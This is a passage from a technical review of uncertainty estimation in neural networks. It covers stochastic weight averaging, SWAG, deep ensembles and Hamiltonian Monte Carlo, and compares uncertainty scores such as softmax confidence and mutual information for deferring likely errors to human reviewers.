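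Making only some of the weights random is faster, and Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, found no systematic benefit from making them all random. They compared four ways of approximating the posterior on eight datasets. With mean-field inference on CIFAR-100, a network with all its weights random had an NLL of 0.944, worse than the ordinary network's 0.862. Randomising only the output layer and the last block of layers gave 0.834. With a Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10, randomising just the input and output layers did slightly better than randomising everything, with 900 times fewer random weights. The best choice of layers varied with the method, so these results don't give a general rule for choosing them. They lend some support to methods for very large models that confine the randomness to small low-rank additions to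 the weights.

### Averaging the weights that training visits

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) uses the path of training itself. It starts from a trained network and continues with a high, constant learning rate. The weights then keep moving around the basin instead of settling at one point. After each pass through the data, SWA takes a snapshot $w_t$, and after $T$ snapshots it averages them:

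$$w_{\text{SWA}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t$$

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) needs only a running average of the weights, so it doesn't have to store every snapshot. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) repeats an earlier explanation of why averaging helps. Ordinary training tends to stop at the edge of a region of good solutions, whereas the average lies closer to the middle, where a small difference between training and test data harms performance less.

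Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages weights rather than predictions, so it produces a single network that gives one prediction per input. Mutual information, the usual disagreement score, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. With only one member, these entropies are equal and the score is zero for every input, so SWA provides no epistemic score. It still provides a softmax confidence, which averaging the weights may improve.

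Evidence that averaging weights improves calibration is mixed. Sämann, Hammam and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation*, combined the weights from two training runs into one network that labels every pixel of a street scene. With weights of 10% and 90%, the expected calibration error (ECE) of one architecture on driving images fell from 0.065 to 0.034, but two other architectures improved by only 0.001 to 0.007. Their procedure differs from stochastic weight averaging (SWA) because it combines separate training runs, and it works only if the two sets of weights are already similar. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, ranked SWA among five methods across several datasets. For single networks, SWA had a better average rank than ordinary training on log-likelihood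 (3.5 against 4.6), but the two tied at 4.1 on ECE.

SWAG (SWA-Gaussian) recovers a spread from the same snapshots. It fits a Gaussian centred on $w_{\text{SWA}}$, with a covariance that describes how the weights moved:

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\Big(w_{\text{SWA}},\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\big)\Big)$$

The diagonal part holds the variance of each weight taken alone, which is the average of its squared values minus the square of its average:

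$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \text{diag}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t^2 - w_{\text{SWA}}^2\Big)$$

The low-rank part records which weights moved together. For each of the last $R$ snapshots, SWAG stores the deviation $d_t = w_t - \bar w_t$ from the running average at that time. These deviations are the columns of a matrix $D$, and

$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{R-1}\,D D^{\top}.$$

Each part contains the variance of the individual weights, so adding them would count it twice. This is why SWAG takes half the sum.

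Two weights are enough to show what the low-rank part does. Suppose the snapshots are $(1,-1)$, $(2,-2)$ and $(3,-3)$, and the network's output depends only on the sum of the two weights, which is zero each time. The average is $(2,-2)$. The diagonal part gives each weight a variance of 2/3. To keep the arithmetic simple, take the deviations from the final average, which gives

$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5/6 & -1/2 \\ -1/2 & 5/6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

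If SWAG sampled from the diagonal part alone, the sum of the weights would have a variance of 4/3, and many sampled networks would behave unlike any network reached during training. The combined covariance reduces this variance to 2/3. The low-rank part alone would keep the sum at exactly zero, but the samples could vary in at most $R$ directions, even in a network with millions of weights.

To sample a network, SWAG draws one random number per weight, $z_1$, and $R$ more, $z_2$, all from a standard Gaussian, and computes

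$$\tilde w = w_{\text{SWA}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\, z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(R-1)}}\, D\, z_2.$$

It repeats this $S$ times and averages the predictions. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using statistics gathered during training. Those statistics do not fit newly sampled weights, so the procedure must recompute them for each new set.

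Maddox and colleagues looked at the posterior along the directions that training had explored. Within a basin it was close to Gaussian, and SWAG matched its shape well. However, SWAG was motivated by a theory that training steps behave like samples from the posterior, and they found that the theory's assumptions don't hold for deep networks. The width of the Gaussian also depends on the learning rate chosen for the averaging phase. SWAG is therefore best seen as a well-motivated heuristic that needs tuning.

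### Deep ensembles, MultiSWAG and the number of basins

A deep ensemble is simpler than any of these. It trains the same architecture $K$ times from different random starts, stores all $K$ networks and averages their predictions. The members usually end in different basins, so this is a multi-basin method. Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field inference, Laplace and SWAG are single-basin methods because they sample around one trained solution.

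Wilson and Izmailov argue that covering several basins matters more than describing one of them well. They say the prediction for a test image changes little within a basin but often changes a lot between basins, so a second sample from the same basin adds little to the average. On their one-dimensional curve-fitting problem, a deep ensemble came closer to the near-exact Bayesian average as they added members, while mean-field inference stayed about equally far away however many samples they drew.

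They also combined the two approaches. MultiSWAG trains $K$ networks separately, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each and gives every Gaussian the same share:

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{N}\big(w^{(k)}_{\text{SWA}},\, \Sigma^{(k)}\big)$$

Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each Gaussian, so five trainings would give 100 predictions per input. Training takes about as long as for a deep ensemble, but prediction takes 20 times as long. The MultiSWA variant keeps only the $K$ averaged networks, so its predictions take the same time as a deep ensemble's. A single SWA network has no disagreement score, but MultiSWA does, because its members come from separate trainings. Sørensen and colleagues used MultiSWA for their sleep recordings.

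Researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble counts as Bayesian. Its inventors offered it in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian methods, and several later comparisons label it non-Bayesian. The argument for that label is that the procedure doesn't try to approximate the posterior, since it gives every member an equal vote without checking how much probability each basin holds. Seligmann and colleagues classify the method as Bayesian but concede that it basically relies on its members happening to land in different basins.

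Wilson and Izmailov reply that a deep ensemble is an approximate posterior made of $K$ spikes, one at each trained solution. Other methods also end up with a finite set of networks after sampling. The aim is an accurate averaged prediction, which a few well-placed networks can provide even if they describe the posterior's shape poorly. Wilson and Izmailov also distinguish deep ensembles from methods that combine models to represent functions no single model could, which remain useful even with unlimited data. The members of a deep ensemble share one architecture and are all attempts at the same solution, so they should converge on one solution as data accumulate, as a Bayesian average does.

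Some methods fall between the two positions. Stein variational gradient descent trains the members together and adds a term that pushes their weights apart, so their diversity doesn't depend only on chance. But the members can't be trained independently, and in Seligmann and colleagues' tests the method took five to ten times as long as training one network.

A method's label matters less than how closely it approximates the true posterior over the network's weights. Researchers can measure this if they have a reference close to that posterior.

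### Sampling from the posterior itself

Two methods try to sample from the posterior directly. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) makes a small change to ordinary training. At each step it estimates the gradient of the loss from a batch of examples, moves the weights downhill and adds random noise of a matching size:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\nabla \hat L(w) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\; z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

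The noise that SGLD adds keeps the weights moving instead of settling into a minimum. In the limit of tiny steps, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. SGLD saves snapshots of the weights along the way and averages their predictions. In practice the steps are not tiny, and estimating the gradient from batches adds more noise, so the samples are biased.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) removes this bias at great expense. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on the loss surface, gives the particle a random push $m$ and simulates its motion in many small steps, each of which needs the gradient over the whole training set. The endpoint is a candidate for the next sample. With $E(w,m) = L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2$ as the particle's total energy, HMC accepts the candidate with probability

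$$\min\big(1,\; e^{E_{\text{start}} - E_{\text{end}}}\big)$$

and otherwise stays where it was. An exact simulation would conserve energy and never reject anything, so this test corrects for the errors of a simulation in finite steps.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step was a full pass through the training data. They ran three independent chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Including the discarded samples, the chains produced 870 samples and took about 61 million passes. Their SGLD run took 10,000 passes, and Seligmann and colleagues trained their ordinary network for 300. The HMC average classified 89.6% of the clean test images correctly, against 88.5% for an ensemble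 of 50 networks and 83.4% for a single one, all without data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). The HMC average was less robust to corrupted images than the methods that needed less computation.

The HMC samples also raise doubts about whether the basins are separate. In a two-dimensional slice through the weights, samples from one chain appeared to lie in separate valleys, but a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated valleys. Izmailov and colleagues therefore infer that regions giving quite different predictions are connected. If so, single-basin methods may miss diversity mainly because they stay close to one solution, and less because a barrier blocks them.

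HMC requires far too much computation for practical use. The table compares the practical methods, where $S$ is the number of samples, $K$ the number of separate trainings and $R$ the number of deviations that SWAG stores. Training times are relative to training one ordinary network and mostly follow Seligmann and colleagues' figures, some of which are estimates.

| Method | Training time | Storage, in copies of the network | Passes per input |
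|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | $S$ |
| Mean-field inference | about 5 | 2 | $S$ |
| IVON | about 3 | 2 | $S$ |
| Last-layer Laplace | about 1 | 1, plus the last layer's covariance | 1, plus $S$ last layers |
| SWA | about 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG | 1 to 1.5 | $R+2$ | $S$ |
| Deep ensemble or MultiSWA | about $K$ | $K$ | $K$ |
| MultiSWAG | $K$ to $1.5K$ | $K(R+2)$ | $K \times S$ |

### How close the methods come to HMC

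Izmailov and colleagues released their HMC samples, so others can check how well a cheap method reproduces the HMC predictions. One measure is top-1 agreement, the share of test images for which both choose the same class. The other is total variation, which compares all the class probabilities:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \big|\,\hat p_k(x_i) - p_k(x_i)\,\big|$$

Here $\hat p$ is the HMC prediction and $p$ is the other method's. If the two methods give pneumothorax probabilities of 0.61 and 0.98, the total variation for that X-ray is 0.37.

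Seligmann and colleagues compared a wide range of methods this way on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, in which noise, blur, weather effects and digital artifacts damage the test images. The table gives their results for clean images and the mildest level of corruption.

| Method | TV, clean | TV, mildly corrupted | Top-1 agreement, clean | Accuracy, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate network | 0.172 | 0.238 | 90.6% | 92.5% |
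| Last-layer Laplace | 0.169 | 0.239 | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Mean-field inference | 0.161 | 0.222 | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| IVON | 0.145 | 0.189 | 87.4% | 84.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.144 | 0.196 | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.132 | 0.184 | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| SWAG | 0.130 | 0.179 | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Ensemble of IVON models | 0.107 | 0.145 | 92.1% | 88.1% |
| MultiSWAG | 0.107 | 0.147 | 92.7% | 94.0% |

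Measured by total variation, SWAG and dropout came closer to HMC than a plain deep ensemble did, although each describes only one basin. IVON tied with the ensemble on clean images and beat it on corrupted ones. MultiSWAG and an ensemble of IVON models came closest. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) similarly reports that ensembles with random members approximated HMC better than ensembles with fixed ones. These results qualify Wilson and Izmailov's view that extra samples from one basin contribute little. Ensembling helped every method that Seligmann and colleagues tried, but adding spread around each solution also helped.

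Top-1 agreement ranks the methods differently. The deep ensemble chose the same class as HMC more often than SWAG, dropout or IVON did, though its lead over dropout was slight. IVON agreed with HMC less often than a single ordinary network did. One likely reason the rankings differ is that total variation also depends on confidence. On clean images, the HMC average was underconfident, with a signed calibration error of +0.068. MultiSWAG and the IVON ensemble were also underconfident, at +0.099 and +0.077, whereas the deep ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated at +0.003. A method can come closer to the HMC probabilities by being similarly underconfident, even when its top class is different.

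Methods that match HMC more closely also don't necessarily predict better. On clean images, the deep ensemble had an NLL of 0.174, against 0.258 for MultiSWAG and 0.320 for HMC. Part of this gap may come from different training conditions, because Izmailov and colleagues used fewer training images and no data augmentation. Even so, ranking methods by closeness to HMC can't show which will flag errors best.

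The earlier comparison by Izmailov and colleagues used the same architecture but an ensemble of 50 networks. The ensemble's total variation from HMC on clean images was 0.115, close to SGLD's 0.110 and lower than mean-field inference's 0.136. The total variation between one HMC chain and the other two combined was 0.074 on clean images and 0.133 on corrupted ones, so part of any method's distance from HMC comes from differences between the HMC chains.

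Sharma and colleagues saw this as a problem for the whole approach. All three chains chose the same class on 90% of the clean test images but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of corruption. To see whether a limited number of samples could explain the disagreement, they resampled one chain repeatedly, and the resampled versions agreed with one another on more than 94% of images for every kind of data. The variation between chains was therefore much larger than the variation within one, which suggests that no single chain had explored the whole posterior.

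Izmailov and colleagues had checked for this problem on clean images and found little sign of it in the predictions. For 91% of the predicted probabilities, a standard test found that one chain varied nearly as much as all three together. The two findings are compatible because the disagreement is worst on corrupted images. HMC is therefore a weaker reference on the images where uncertainty scores matter most. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge the criticism. Their result that MultiSWAG comes closer to these HMC samples than a single network does probably still holds because the gap is large, but the smaller differences among SWAG, dropout and IVON are less certain.

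### Whether local spread adds anything to an ensemble

MultiSWAG's closeness to HMC suggests that each ensemble member should have its own local spread. Jordahn and colleagues tested this more thoroughly than earlier work, and the answer depended on ensemble size. They trained each of their models 30 times on two image datasets, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, and a task of predicting a molecular property. They then applied a local treatment to each trained network (SWA, SWAG, last-layer Laplace, or a Laplace approximation reshaped by a normalising flow, which is a learned transformation) and built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks. The table shows the average rank by test log-likelihood among the five options, where 1 is best.

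| Treatment of each member | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (point estimate) | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laplace with normalising flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

For a single network, SWAG was clearly the best and no treatment was the worst. In ensembles of 10 and 20 networks, the order reversed, and the plain deep ensemble ranked first on both log-likelihood and ECE. Ensembles of SWA networks came second. Because each SWA member is a single set of weights, part of SWAG's advantage may come from a better centre for its distribution rather than from the spread around it.

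Jordahn and colleagues ruled out too few samples and equal voting weights as explanations. Results had levelled off by 200 samples, and voting weights fitted on validation data came out almost exactly equal. Reducing the spread did help. When they multiplied every member's covariance by a factor between 0.001 and 1, the best factor was below 1 for nearly every ensemble. On CIFAR-10, ensembles of 5 or 10 SWAG models with a partly reduced spread beat both the plain ensemble and the SWAG ensemble with its full spread, though the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

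One explanation they suggest is that each member is tuned alone. A single network is usually overconfident, so tuning gives it enough spread to correct that. Averaging several networks then lowers confidence again, leaving the ensemble underconfident. Seligmann and colleagues' results on clean CIFAR-10 fit this account. A single SWAG model was already underconfident, with a signed calibration error of +0.042, and MultiSWAG was more so, at +0.099. Other possible explanations include crude Gaussian approximations and a poorly chosen prior.

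Local spread kept one advantage even in ensembles of 10 and 20, where the best version with it was slightly better at recognising out-of-distribution inputs but had a worse log-likelihood on familiar ones. The best type of spread varied with the dataset and architecture. Jordahn and colleagues did not measure how well each method ranked errors above correct answers, so their results do not show whether local spread helps to flag mistakes.

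Their advice to practitioners depends on memory. If there is room for only a few networks, they recommend a last-layer method, which adds useful uncertainty with little extra storage. If there is room for more, they recommend adding members to a plain ensemble. SWAG stored 100 deviations per network in most of their experiments, so one SWAG model takes up as much memory as about 100 ordinary networks, though it needs only one training run instead of 100.

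## Turning many predictions into one uncertainty score

Sampling $S$ networks produces $S$ sets of class probabilities for the same input, but a system that defers doubtful inputs to a person compares a single score with its threshold. Different formulas for combining the same predictions into that score can lead the system to defer different inputs.

Let $p_k^{(s)}$ be the probability that network $s$ gives to class $k$, and let $\bar p_k$ be its average over the $S$ networks. Most scores start from this average, called the Bayesian model average.

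The simplest score is the softmax confidence of this average, $\max_k \bar p_k$, where a low value means doubt. Another is its entropy. For any set of class probabilities,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is 0.693 nats.

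### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of the average splits exactly into doubt within the networks and differences between them. Writing out the first $\bar p_k$ as an average over the networks gives

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_s\sum_k p_k^{(s)} \log \bar p_k .$$

Since $\log \bar p_k = \log p_k^{(s)} - \log\big(p_k^{(s)}/\bar p_k\big)$, this becomes

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s H\big(p^{(s)}\big)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s\sum_k p_k^{(s)} \log\frac{p_k^{(s)}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{mutual information}} .$$

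The usual aleatoric score is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, which is high when the networks spread probability across several classes. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between each network's prediction and the averaged prediction, so it is never negative and is zero only when all the networks give the same probabilities. Researchers use it as an epistemic score because it equals the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning which sampled network is correct.

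Predictive variance measures disagreement more directly, as the squared distance of each network's probabilities from the average:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \big(p_k^{(s)} - \bar p_k\big)^2 .$$

Some studies use the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability instead.

### Three inputs, three networks

Suppose three networks sort inputs into two classes. The table shows the probability that each network gives to the more likely class for three inputs, and the uncertainty scores calculated from those probabilities.

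| Input | Three predictions | Average | Entropy of average | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.405 | 0.262 | 0.143 | 0.034 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

If the averages are calibrated, the classifier is wrong on 40% of inputs like A, 14% of inputs like B and 1% of inputs like C. Softmax confidence and entropy both rank A first for deferral and C last, which is the right order. Mutual information and variance rank B first and give A and C the same score, although the classifier is 40 times as likely to be wrong on inputs like A as on inputs like C.

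Suppose there are 100 inputs of each kind, with 55 expected errors among the 300, and a reviewer has time to check 100. Using softmax confidence, the reviewer would check every A, leaving 15 errors among the 200 accepted answers, or 7.5%. Using mutual information, the reviewer would check every B, leaving 41 errors, or 20.5%. Choosing inputs at random would leave an error rate of about 18%. The AUROC for errors is 0.79 for confidence and 0.45 for mutual information, which is slightly worse than guessing.

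This example favours confidence because it assumes that the average already contains everything relevant to the chance of error. If all three networks gave a fourth input 0.86, it would have the same average as B, and so the same confidence and entropy, but zero mutual information. Disagreement would help catch errors if the classifier were wrong more often on inputs like B than on inputs with a unanimous 0.86. This is possible even if the classifier is calibrated, because calibration only requires that 86% of all answers given with that confidence are right.

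### Errors on clean images

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the main earlier benchmark of such scores in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and tested them on thirteen tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet they started from the same pre-trained ResNet-50 network, trained each method for 50 passes through the data, and repeated the best configuration with five random seeds. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions for each image, among them a five-member deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and last-layer Laplace. They computed up to fourteen scores from each spread, including all those defined above, and kept whichever worked best for that method and task.

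Even with this advantage, most methods scored within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary point-estimate network at telling wrong answers from right ones on clean ImageNet images. The deep ensemble and dropout scored slightly above it, and Laplace and SWAG slightly below. Two evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, scored considerably higher, but their classifiers were less accurate, and their lead disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues compared the methods at similar accuracy. Laplace markedly improved calibration but was no better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

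The choice of score mattered more for some methods than for others. For the deep ensemble, mutual information and a related disagreement score were among the worst of the fourteen at finding errors. For HET-XL, a method that learns how much noise to add to the network's internal representation of each image, they did as well as the scores based on the average. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that practitioners should choose a score by testing it on the data at hand, as they would a training setting. The ranking of methods changed substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on nine of the thirteen tasks.

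Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied a related signal that helps explain why agreement adds so little. Bayesian methods vary the weights, but this study varied the input. It applied six mild changes to each image, such as a two-degree rotation or slight blur, and recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. With four pre-trained networks on four image collections, this consistency score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.819, against 0.876 for the softmax confidence of the unaltered image. The consistency score did worse in all 16 combinations and took 8 to 15 times as much computing time.

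Their explanation starts from the margin, the gap between the two highest raw scores that the network produces before the softmax. A change to the image moves the raw scores by some displacement $\Delta$, and it can flip the label only if

$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert .$$

With raw scores of 5 and 2, for example, the margin is 3. The smallest displacement that closes it lowers the first score by 1.5 and raises the second by 1.5. Its length is $3/\sqrt 2$, or about 2.12. Whether a label flips therefore depends on the margin, which the ordinary output already contains, and on the size of the displacement, which is new information. Consistency can improve on confidence only if, among images with the same output, the scores of misclassified images tend to move differently from those of correctly classified ones.

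Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and found almost no such difference. Within a group, the size of the displacement separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.515. In a typical run, about 15 of the roughly 600 predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong. Label stability detected these confident errors with an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the plain margin.

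The inequality holds whatever changes the raw scores, including a switch to a different sampled network. Whether sampling weights changes the scores more for wrong answers than for right ones has to be measured separately. Kalita and Singh's results suggest that extra predictions are better averaged than reduced to a count of how many agree. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they averaged the predictions for flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image, and the confidence of that average detected errors with an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for a single pass. In a separate group of 13 networks, averaging only matched the single pass at 0.865, while counting how many copies received the same label gave 0.742.

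Consistency added information where the ordinary output was badly misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. The most useful change was blur, which removes some of the noise and so some of the false evidence for the wrong class. But using this information required labelled examples with the same type of noise. A formula that combined confidence and consistency gained 0.13 AUROC when Kalita and Singh fitted it to such images, and 0.009 when they fitted it to clean images.

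### Whether the two parts measure different things

Although the entropy splits exactly into two parts, those parts may not respond to different kinds of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked ImageNet images by average member entropy (the aleatoric score) and by mutual information (the epistemic score), then compared the rankings. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, and it reached 0.99 for some. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. The two scores therefore picked out nearly the same images in practice.

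This is partly due to the arithmetic. Both parts are computed from the same probabilities, and a probability with average $\bar p_k$ has a variance of at most $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$. That limit is 0.24 at an average of 0.6 but only 0.0099 at 0.99, so networks that are confident on average can disagree only slightly. The data also contribute, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training set and the networks learn less about them.

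To estimate how much correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was unavoidable, Mucsányi and colleagues measured each image's true ambiguity as the entropy of labels from several human annotators and compared it with the methods' epistemic estimates. That correlation was at most 0.45, so they attribute the remaining correlation to the formulas. The aleatoric estimates were also weak. Even with the best score for each method, their correlation with the annotators' disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost all methods.

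Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, argue that the way the networks were trained is partly responsible. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random, which adds noise without changing the images. An ideal epistemic score would barely react. They divided the percentage rise in mutual information by the percentage rise in average member entropy. When they trained the whole network with a Bayesian method, this ratio never exceeded 0.04 on either of two image collections. When they froze a pre-trained network and made only the final part Bayesian, it was between 0.74 and 1.83. Mutual information can still rise noticeably when the ratio is small if the average entropy has grown many times over.

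Results from genomics are less favourable, although those networks were also trained from scratch. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, simulated DNA sequences, each with a short pattern that one of six proteins recognises, and trained networks to name the protein. They then swapped half of the labels between two of the proteins. More data of this kind would not tell those two apart, so the sampled networks should all agree on giving each of them 50%. But mutual information on predictions of those two proteins rose roughly 16- to 70-fold for mean-field inference, dropout and a ten-member ensemble. For the other four proteins it changed at most about fourfold. Saran and colleagues think each network fitted the wrong labels in its own way. High mutual information can therefore be a sign of bad labels as well as missing data.

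### Variance, mutual information and the class at stake

Choosing between variance and mutual information matters much less than choosing between either of them and confidence. Saran and colleagues compared the two disagreement scores on three genomic tasks with three sampling methods, using the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability in place of variance. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, was between 0.85 and 0.98. A tau of 0.85 means that about 92% of pairs of inputs are in the same order under both scores. The standard deviation agreed less closely with the entropy of the average prediction, with a tau between 0.40 and 0.95.

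The reason is that mutual information is approximately a weighted sum of variances. Approximating the entropy around the average prediction by a quadratic curve gives, as Toure and Stephens show,

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \sum_k C_k, \qquad C_k = \frac{\text{Var}[p_k]}{2\,\bar p_k}.$$

For input B, both classes have a variance of 0.0338. The likelier class contributes $0.0338/(2\times 0.86) = 0.020$ and the less likely one $0.0338/(2\times 0.14) = 0.121$. Their sum is 0.140, close to the exact mutual information of 0.143. On 7,948 retina photographs, the sum and the exact value ranked images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.998. The approximation is less reliable when a class has a very low average probability but a few samples give it a much higher one.

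The sampling method can matter more than the formula. In another of Saran and colleagues' tasks, networks identified the type of a bone marrow cell from its gene activity with about 99% accuracy. Among the tenth of cells with the highest standard deviation, mean-field inference misclassified 11%, against 1.2% overall. The deep ensemble misclassified 0.6% of its most uncertain tenth, against 1.1% overall, so reviewing those cells would have found fewer errors than reviewing the same number at random. The ensemble's members gave different probabilities for cells that they all classified correctly, and 93% of the cells it flagged belonged to one cell type.

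Splitting mutual information by class is useful when some mistakes are worse than others. Toure and Stephens graded diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs pooled from three public collections. They classed two of the four grades as critical because patients with those grades need treatment. Their Bayesian network, sampled 30 times per image, was right 80% of the time. They used the larger $C_k$ of the two critical grades as the deferral score, then measured the share of accepted critical images that the system wrongly graded as safe.

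| Score used to defer | Missed critical images, 80% of images accepted | Average over all levels of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43.9% | 63.9% |
| Entropy of the average | 40.1% | 60.4% |
| Mutual information | 33.9% | 43.6% |
| Largest critical $C_k$ | 30.2% | 28.5% |

Here mutual information clearly beat confidence, the reverse of the three-input example. The measure differs, though, because it ignores false alarms and confusion between the two safe grades or between the two critical ones. In the table, the average for confidence over all levels is far above its value at 80%, so confidence did worse on this measure as more images were deferred. This is probably because the network seldom gives a rare severe grade a high probability, so correctly recognised severe cases have low confidence and go to a person, while confident "safe" answers on damaged eyes are accepted.

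Toure and Stephens did not test the most obvious alternative, which is to defer an image when the averaged probability of a critical grade is too high. That score also targets missed disease and needs no measure of disagreement, so their comparison doesn't establish that measuring disagreement helped. $C_k$ also lost its advantage when the sampling method changed. With Monte Carlo dropout, its average over all levels of coverage was 41.9% (lower is better), almost the same as mutual information at 42.5%. The best score with dropout, at 19.7%, was one that is high only when the samples shift probability back and forth between safe and critical grades. It also came first with a five-member ensemble. A clinic would need its own labelled cases to find out which score suits its classifier.

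### The case for epistemic scores on unfamiliar inputs

A defender of mutual information can answer that it is meant to detect inputs unlike the training data, not ordinary errors. Input A may be a blurred or borderline image of a familiar kind, on which more training data would not help, so a score that measures the limits of the model's knowledge should be low for it.

Some evidence suggests that mutual information detects unfamiliar inputs better than softmax confidence does. Toure and Stephens trained a Bayesian network on pictures of clothing and tested whether its scores could pick out handwritten Japanese characters. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.724, against 0.665 for softmax confidence. In a second test, the network predicted deaths among intensive-care patients, and the unfamiliar cases were newborns. The AUROC was 0.802 for mutual information and 0.688 for confidence. The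 sum of the per-class scores did slightly better than mutual information in both tests.

Saran and colleagues applied networks trained on human RNA to eight coronavirus genomes, for which no binding labels exist. The standard deviation ranked viral sequences above human ones with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.89, depending on the sampling method. A threshold that flagged 5% of the human sequences flagged only 26% to 41% of the viral ones. The test did not include softmax confidence.

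The answer does not hold for every unfamiliar input. When Mucsányi and colleagues used corrupted photographs as the unfamiliar images, average member entropy almost always recognised them better than mutual information did. The answer also does not solve the problem of detecting errors, because the tests with Japanese characters, newborns and viruses measured only whether a score could recognise the source of an input.

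For deferring likely errors, the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction is the sensible default. The entropy of that prediction is a close substitute, and it already includes disagreement because mutual information is one of its two parts. With more than two classes, entropy can be slightly worse at ranking inputs by their chance of error. A prediction of 50%, 50% and 0% has lower entropy than one of 60%, 20% and 20%, but if both are calibrated it is wrong more often. Scores for a particular class are worth testing when missing that class is the more serious mistake. Mutual information or variance may help to recognise unfamiliar inputs if a test on realistic examples shows an advantage over confidence and entropy.

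A system that needs to catch both errors and unfamiliar inputs may do better with two scores from different places in the network than with one entropy split into two parts. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary network's softmax entropy with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15, so their information was largely separate. However, the Mahalanobis score did not separate right answers from wrong ones on familiar images, and tuning it required a sample of the unfamiliar images it was meant to detect.

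## Noisy, blurred and corrupted inputs

To test whether uncertainty rises along with errors, researchers often corrupt labeled test images by a known amount. The original labels still apply, so researchers can count the extra errors and check whether the misclassified images received high uncertainty scores.

### The corruption benchmarks

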